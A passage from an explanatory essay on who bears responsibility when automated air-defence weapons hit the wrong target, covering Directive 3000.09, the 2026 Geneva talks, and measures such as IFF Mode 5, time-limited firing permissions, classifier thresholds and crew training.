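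The most common reply to Sparrow is that whoever authorises the use of a weapon is responsible for it. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, argued in 2013 that someone can still be responsible for an engagement that no human controls, because people decide how to program the system and when to use it. Armies already treat standing orders this way. A commander who declares weapons free is responsible for that decision even though he does not choose the individual targets.

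This works well for the first version of the ambulance case, because leaving automatic mode on was a decision with a known and avoidable risk. It works less well for the page 40 case. If the tester's superiors cut her warning from the summary, the commander authorised a system that differed from the one described to him, and some of the blame is theirs. The reply therefore depends on someone giving commanders error rates and the conditions in which those rates hold. It also justifies blaming the commander for the risk he took, which was the same whether or not an ambulance came by. An army that applied this reasoning consistently would also discipline commanders who took the same risk without causing harm.

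In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, organisations often blame the nearest human operator, even though that person had little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

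In the ambulance case, investigators would probably begin with the operator, because she had an override and did not use it. But she had 12 seconds and nothing to check the label against. If she had overridden every shot she could not confirm, the base would have had no defence. Disciplining her would not change the training data, the summary or the standing order. Blaming her would be fairer if she had heard the ambulance pilot on the radio and ignored him.

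The record only partly supports Elish's claim about who takes the blame. The 1988 inquiry blamed the Vincennes's crew and cleared Aegis, although nobody was punished, and Iran gave its heaviest sentence to the man nearest the missile. But after the Patriot shootdowns, Hawley's team and the Defense Science Board put much of the blame on the system's design and the Army's training. Elish's idea is a useful warning for investigators, but they can't use it to determine who is responsible.

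Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states should be liable for serious violations of the law of war by their autonomous weapons, even when no person acted intentionally or recklessly. A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer owes compensation. Under her proposal, the ambulance families would claim compensation from the state without having to prove that the developer, tester, commander or operator was at fault. They would be paid in both versions of the case and would not need page 40, which the military would almost certainly classify.

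One objection is that such a rule would treat identical victims differently, since the families might get nothing if a human crew had made the same reasonable mistake. Crootof later argued for extending war torts to other weapons, which would solve this. Enforcement is a harder problem. The families could not automatically take their claim to an international court, and Russia's response to MH17 shows how little a ruling achieves if the state rejects it. Taxpayers would also fund the payment, so the commander might change nothing unless it came out of a budget he cared about. But compensation does not rule out discipline, and the families should not have to wait for an army to decide whom to blame.

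### What the Pentagon requires

The US rules for such weapons are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Department of Defense revised it in January 2023. An official called the revision "a clarification, not a major change" in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

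The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. What is "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the situation. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Such a system must pass realistic tests and finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions. Operators must be able to understand its displays. People who authorise, direct or operate it must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, so the Pentagon broadly agrees with Schmitt on responsibility.

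Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before fielding. But the directive exempts human-supervised systems that defend a crewed ship or base against sudden or massed attacks. The exemption covers Phalanx and largely covers Patriot, and it would cover the battery that shot down the ambulance. Yet of all automatic weapons, this kind has the longest public record of shooting down the wrong aircraft. The testing rules still apply to these systems.

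The deputy secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. Legislative text collected by the Emerging Technology Observatory would require the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days and give the reason and expected duration.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive again and ordered a review every year after that, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The deadline fell in early September, but officials were still working on the revision later that month, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian summary of a Washington Post report. Part of the argument is over what counts as an autonomous weapon, as Tan (2026) describes in *The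 Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. That definition determines which weapons get the senior review.

The memorandum does little to settle who answers for a wrong target. Small Wars Journal (2026) says it keeps commanders at every level "personally accountable" for certain obligations, but according to Mondaq, their accountability concerns Americans' privacy and civil liberties. The memorandum does weaken the case for blaming developers. It directs agencies to use contract terms that stop companies from disabling an AI system or preventing its use, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons, while Hegseth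 insisted on any use the Pentagon considered lawful. If a developer may not restrict how a commander uses its classifier, more of the responsibility for a reckless use should fall on the commander and the government.

The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April. The new text describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas today a human initiates them, according to a Bloomberg story republished by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. It says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but contains none. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always "in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This doesn't contradict the doctrine, since the official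 was describing current practice.

### The treaty talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties act by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

In early September 2026, negotiators worked on a draft text with a clause that would have required a person to verify AI-identified military targets before an attack. The United States and Russia got the clause removed, along with requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which also relays The Washington Post. Adevărul adds that the two delegations pressed their changes for about 15 hours on the last day, after the UN had switched off its cameras and asked civil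 society groups to leave.

Even without that clause, Article 57 requires states to do everything feasible to verify their targets, but it allows a planner to verify a whole class of targets in advance. The clause would have required someone to look at each target, much as centralised control does for aircraft. It might have been unworkable for a gun like Phalanx, which has only seconds to stop a missile, unless the final text made an exception for such weapons.

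The convention's review conference in November had to decide what to do next. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Supporters of binding rules argue that armies are fielding these weapons faster than diplomats can agree on rules, and that weak rules would leave nobody clearly accountable.

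The United States, Russia and Israel opposed a commitment to binding rules. American and Russian diplomats have long maintained that the law of war already covers these weapons. They are partly right, because Article 57 and the rules on doubt apply whether a person or a machine identifies the target. But existing law sets no minimum testing standard for classifiers and no time limit on automatic mode, the two things that mattered most in the ambulance case. The United States has also argued that automation could make attacks more precise and spare civilians, but nobody has yet shown this for target identification in general.

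The talks ran past four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. Russia's procedural objections had already forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The parties agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument but left open whether it will be binding. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) explains that the expert group drafting it can recommend a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement". The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that a month earlier, 163 states in a General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations.

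According to the Greek outlet InfoCom, some observers and former military officials think states should be ready to negotiate outside the convention, where no single country could block them. Governments did this for landmines in the 1990s and cluster bombs in the 2000s and got treaties within a couple of years, though the United States and Russia have joined neither.

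## What reduces these errors, and at what cost?

Armed forces can make fewer of these mistakes without waiting for a treaty. Some remedies make crews less quick to fire, so they miss more threats when an attack is real. Others give crews better information, which mostly takes money, training time and planning.

### Narrowing the permission

The simplest measure is to move from weapons free to weapons tight, so that crews may no longer fire on unidentified tracks. It wouldn't have saved the Tornado or the Iranian airliner, because the crews that shot them down thought they had identified an attacker and fired in self-defence. The 2003 ban on Patriot fire is the nearest thing to a field test, but it provides little evidence of how much such restrictions weaken air defence, because no heavy missile attack followed.

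A time limit on permission to fire reduces the errors that occur when the permission outlasts the threat. In the air ambulance example, automatic mode stayed on for six weeks while harmless aircraft passed at about 1.2 an hour, which brought the chance of at least one wrong shot to about 70%. If the permission had lapsed after two hours, two or three harmless aircraft would have passed, and the chance would have been about 0.2%.

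The obvious drawback of expiry is that a permission may lapse during a raid. A warning ten minutes beforehand would help, as would a setting that requires operator consent after expiry instead of blocking the weapon. Renewal can also become a habit, and a commander who renews every two hours for six weeks is back at 70%. The case for expiry rests on calculations like this because there seems to be no published trial with real units.

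The United States, by contrast, has loosened its area limits. Altman (2026), in *Airspace Closure Over Laser Weapon Use A Glaring Example Of Drone Defense Policy Struggles*, describes December 2025 guidance that removed the "fence-line" limit on where commanders of US bases could act against drones. An official told him that commanders were now limited by the range of their base's equipment and its ability to coordinate with local authorities.

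Letting a base act beyond its fence makes sense because a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers a kilometre in 50 seconds. If the base has to wait until the drone reaches the fence, it has almost no time to respond. But doubling the radius of a circular zone quadruples its area, and probably brings in about four times as many harmless drones. A base could gain most of the time without most of the risk by tracking and investigating drones in a wide zone and firing only in a narrower one inside it. The drawback is that a spy drone could watch the base from outside the firing zone.

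Requiring a second cue cut false engagements by 90% in the earlier example but nearly tripled missed threats. That tradeoff may be worthwhile if the second cue can fail independently of the first. A missing IFF reply shouldn't count as a cue unless the crew has recently seen its own equipment work. The Gettysburg's crew could have challenged an aircraft they knew was friendly, and if it hadn't answered, they would have had reason to suspect the ship's IFF. This check takes seconds, but it can't reveal a fault in the target's transponder, like the Tornado's.

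### When a unit loses contact

Under American doctrine, a unit that loses contact with headquarters keeps following the last orders it received. Those orders may date from the height of a raid, and headquarters cannot tell the unit when the raid is over. Iran says the operator who shot down Flight 752 was under the opposite rule, which forbids firing without contact. An enemy could keep a whole force under that rule from firing by jamming its radios.

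A better arrangement is a separate order, written in advance, that takes effect when contact fails. It could still allow fire on ballistic missiles, because no airliner flies like one, but require stronger identification for anything that might be an aircraft. It could also list other links for the crew to try, such as a neighbouring battery. Some enemy aircraft would get through, and an enemy who knew of the order would have another reason to jam communications. A commander might accept these risks for a launcher beside a working airport but not for one at the front.

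Such an order would not have saved the Tornado, which the cut-off battery's computer had labelled an anti-radiation missile. A crew can also respond to that kind of missile by switching off the radar it homes on. But some of these missiles can store the radar's location, and the battery can't detect ballistic missiles while its radar is off.

### Telling the shooter who is out there

Mode 5 is the encrypted IFF mode that replaces Mode 4, which the Tornado failed to answer. Its transponders reply after random delays so that replies from aircraft flying close together do not garble each other. It also has a challenge for use just before firing, which is meant to draw a reply even from a transponder on standby.

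Mode 5 had a troubled start. *Mark XIIA IFF*, an early Pentagon assessment, warned that each service was developing its own equipment, some of which might be incompatible and "ineffective in preventing fratricide". Around 2009, testers were still finding false targets, swapped tracks and poor reliability. In June 2013, US and allied forces spent two weeks testing equipment from several manufacturers off the American east coast. A year later, DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, concluded that the transponders and interrogators it listed worked together. This is good evidence of compatibility, but it does not measure how much friendly fire Mode 5 prevents.

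If fewer friends failed to reply, silence would be much stronger evidence of an enemy. In an earlier example, 20% of friends failed to reply and 5% of targets were enemies, so a silent target had a 21% chance of being an enemy. If only 2% of friends fail to reply, the chance rises to 72%. But a crew that has learned to treat silence as a sign of an enemy is more likely to mistake a friend for one when its own interrogator breaks, because every friend will then seem silent. The Gettysburg's IFF failed ten years after Mode 5 was due to enter service.

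Mode 5 causes almost no delay in combat and does not let attackers pass as friendly unless an enemy obtains working equipment and codes. The cost is in equipping every ally's aircraft and batteries with compatible sets beforehand. Mode 5 is for military use only, so it cannot protect an airliner.

Shared track data can identify an aircraft that does not answer. Other screens in the Gettysburg's strike group showed the jets as friendly. But in 2003, data shared between linked Patriot batteries increased confidence in a false missile track. A network should therefore show which sensor each label came from, so that a crew can tell two separate sightings from one that the network has repeated. Sharing tracks also requires allies to reveal where their aircraft are, which they may not want to do.

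Planners can prevent some of these errors by routing aircraft around Patriot's arcs of fire. The British inquiry criticised return routes that did not account for those arcs. A detour protects aircraft even if every transponder fails, but it uses more fuel and makes the route more predictable. It does little for a damaged jet that has to fly straight home.

Closing the airspace is the surest way to protect airliners. It doesn't slow the defenders or make them miss threats, so Iran could have protected Flight 752 without restraining its missile crews. But a closure burdens travellers and airlines, and a government may also worry that it will warn the enemy of an attack.

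Airspace closures need exceptions. After the border agency's drone was shot down at Fort Hancock, the FAA restricted a larger area for four months but let ambulance and rescue flights through if they first contacted air traffic control, which would coordinate with the military's border task force (Altman and Newdick, 2026, *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small*). This arrangement is sensible because the soldiers should learn of each flight before they see it.

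But an airspace closure does not protect anyone who is allowed inside. The FAA had already restricted flights around Fort Hancock when the soldiers fired, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The restrictions may even have made the drone look more suspicious, since most other aircraft were supposed to stay away.

### What US agencies changed after Texas

Permission to share data does not ensure that anyone sends it or looks at it. The December 2025 guidance allowed the Pentagon to share drone tracks with the Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent department. Two months later, soldiers shot at a CBP drone without realising it was CBP's, people familiar with the incident told Insurance Journal.

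Much of the response addressed a different danger, that lasers might harm passing aircraft. In March the Pentagon and the FAA arranged tests at White Sands in New Mexico, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After airspace snafus, Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Integrating Counter-Drone Systems into the National Airspace* (2026) explains that the agreement that followed in April allows pre-approved use of the lasers under defined conditions, which should mean fewer emergency closures. Later systems for use inside the United States will include this kind of safety assessment from the start, according to the FAA (2026). However, quicker approval does not help a crew recognise a friendly drone.

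Shared sensors are more relevant. The Department of War's *Joint Interagency Task Force 401 Enhances Counter-UAS Capability* describes 13 new border sensors that feed a network shared between agencies. A national version was still far from ready in August. In DefenseScoop's *One year in, America's counter-drone task force* (2026), the task force's commander admits that much work remains.

Soldiers shot down three more drones that month. A military spokesperson told CBS News that they had fired "in coordination with all partners operating along the border". If this means that someone asks CBP before each shot, it directly fixes the February failure, and a half-minute call does little harm when the target is a smuggler's camera. The military did not describe the procedure. In a statement published by DVIDS, a military media service, it said only that the drones were hostile because they directly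 supported activities that physically threatened US personnel. Officials later credited the laser with a 75% fall in drone activity, but smugglers may simply have stayed away, so the fall doesn't show that the soldiers identified every drone correctly.

In the autumn, the government banned unauthorised drones below 400 feet within one nautical mile of the border, according to FedScoop's *DOT sets up no-drone zone along southern border*. With hobbyists barred, an unknown drone there is more likely to be a smuggler's. CBP's drones are presumably authorised, so soldiers still need to know where those drones are.

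On 9 November, five departments signed a broader memorandum under which the FAA will assess the safety of proposed counter-drone systems and can restrict airspace if it finds the precautions inadequate (DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026)). The departments will also coordinate field tests and share data (MeriTalk's *Five Federal Agencies Agree to Coordinate Counter-Drone Technology, Aviation Safety*). The FAA will review "airspace deconfliction measures", which might include telling laser crews about friendly drones. The departments did not publish the text, so outsiders can't tell whether it requires anyone to check before firing.

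### Training crews, and rehearsing how to stop

The Gettysburg's crew needed more time with the rest of its strike group. The Navy has since set up an Office of Warfighting Advantage to bring the lessons of accidents into training, but it has 18,000 unfilled posts at sea, according to Breaking Defense. Longer joint exercises take ships, tankers and fuel that commanders may want elsewhere.

After the shootdowns of 2003, Hawley's team tried training Patriot crews through repeated, deliberate practice instead of rote drills, with expert instructors coaching soldiers from an operational unit. Hawley reports in Armed Forces Journal that the results were positive, though he gives no figures and his team was testing its own idea. The Army let units acquire the training equipment but did little to adopt the method. It also kept moving people to new jobs, even though it takes several years of full-time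 work just to become competent. Developing expert crews requires leaving them in place, which disrupts careers and postings elsewhere.

Crews should also practise with broken equipment. An instructor can switch off the IFF or delay the data link without telling anyone, then time how long the crew takes to notice. The rifle experiments support this indirectly, because people who knew how reliable their aid was handled an "unknown" better. Some exercises will go badly, but failures do much less harm in a simulator than at sea.

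A duty to challenge the captain works best if every challenge triggers a specific check. TADMUS training made officers notice more conflicting evidence, but someone still has to act on it. When an officer on the Vincennes called out "possible COMAIR", a rule could have required someone to read the altitude twice, ten seconds apart. Rogers had time for that, but a captain with a missile one minute away may not, so the rule should name the quickest useful check for each kind of target.

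Units also need to practice the cease-fire call. In the Gettysburg's strike group, almost five minutes passed without an order to stop, which was far too long to protect the second jet. Anyone who suspects friendly fire should be able to make the call. Each shooter should have to acknowledge it, because the soldiers who killed the third hostage in Shejaiya had not heard the order to cease fire. A mistaken call could leave a ship undefended in a real attack, so the call could apply to only one track, or lapse after 30 seconds unless a commander extends it. An enemy might also imitate the call, so it needs authentication, which adds delay.

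### Constraining the machine

An "unknown" answer from a classifier helps only if it stops the weapon from firing and someone can then find out more. In the signal detection example with a sensitivity of 2, a single cut-off at 1.0 led the machine to engage 16% of harmless tracks and miss 16% of hostile ones. If the machine instead fires only above 1.5, dismisses anything below 0.5, and passes the rest to an operator, the operator receives about 24% of the harmless tracks and about 24% of the hostile ones.

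| What happens to the "unknown" tracks | False engagements | Missed threats |
|---|---|---|
| The operator gets 80% of them right | 12% | 12% |
| The operator guesses | 19% | 19% |
| Nobody looks, and the weapon holds fire | 7% | 31% |

The operator has to be correct more than about 62% of the time to improve on the single cut-off. That should be easy with a telephone line to air traffic control and much harder with only the machine's display. Reviewing tracks also takes time, and a raid can produce more unknown tracks than one person can review.

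Testing in the conditions of use can catch faults like the one the Air Force found in its missile classifier when it tried the software on data from a different sensor. A classifier should be allowed to trigger automatic fire only in conditions that testers have covered. But testing can take years, while a new type of drone can appear over a battlefield within weeks. DOT&E began overseeing Mode 5 in 2006 and published its compatibility results in 2014. A compromise is to let a classifier raise alerts, but not fire, in conditions where it hasn't been tested.

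Logs can help prevent a mistake from being repeated, though they cannot prevent the first one. The Vincennes's tapes proved that the airliner was climbing, but not what the senior officers' consoles displayed. A useful log would record the raw sensor data, every IFF challenge, the software version, what each screen displayed and who approved the shot. It should also cover near misses, such as those in 2003 when Patriot radars locked on to friendly aircraft but no missile was fired. Logging causes no delay in combat. Its main drawbacks are the storage it requires, the risk that an enemy captures the records, and resistance from officers who fear what the records will reveal.

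After a wrong engagement, an army can withdraw the weapon until it knows the cause. The F/A-18 was lost ten days after the Tornado, but the British findings did not come out until 2004, and leaving troops without missile defence for that long could have led to more deaths than it prevented. Withdrawing only the function that failed keeps more of the defence in place but is easier to get wrong. A ban on engaging supposed anti-radiation missiles would have protected other aircraft misidentified as the Tornado was, but not the F/A-18, which the Patriot units took for a ballistic missile. It would have been safer to suspend all automatic fire, find a provisional cause within days, and restore the functions one by one.

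### What about the raid?

Many air defenders would object that rules like these get people killed. If 20 missiles appear together, each a minute from impact, an operator who needs 15 seconds to approve each shot can approve only four in time. Requiring a second cue, blocking fire on targets labeled "unknown" and setting a cautious rule for lost communications all make this worse, and an enemy who knows the rules can plan around them. The Stark's crew had permission to fire and still waited too long, so training crews to be more cautious could also lead to more delays like that one.

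The objection is right about fast missiles fired in large numbers, and automatic fire against them is probably worth its risks while the raid lasts. It is a poor reason to leave the same setting on afterwards, or to use it against aircraft when there is time to ask. It also doesn't apply to the Black Hawks, the school at Minab or the drone at Fort Hancock, where no attack forced anyone to fire before checking.

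The objection largely does not apply to Mode 5, independent track data, better routes, closed airspace, realistic tests and expert crews. These measures improve identification, or keep harmless aircraft away, before the shooting starts, so they do not require anyone to hold fire for longer. Defenders can even use the whole improvement in identification to miss fewer threats. If sensitivity rises from 2 to 3 and the criterion stays at 1.0, missed threats fall from 16% to about 2%, while false engagements remain at 16%.
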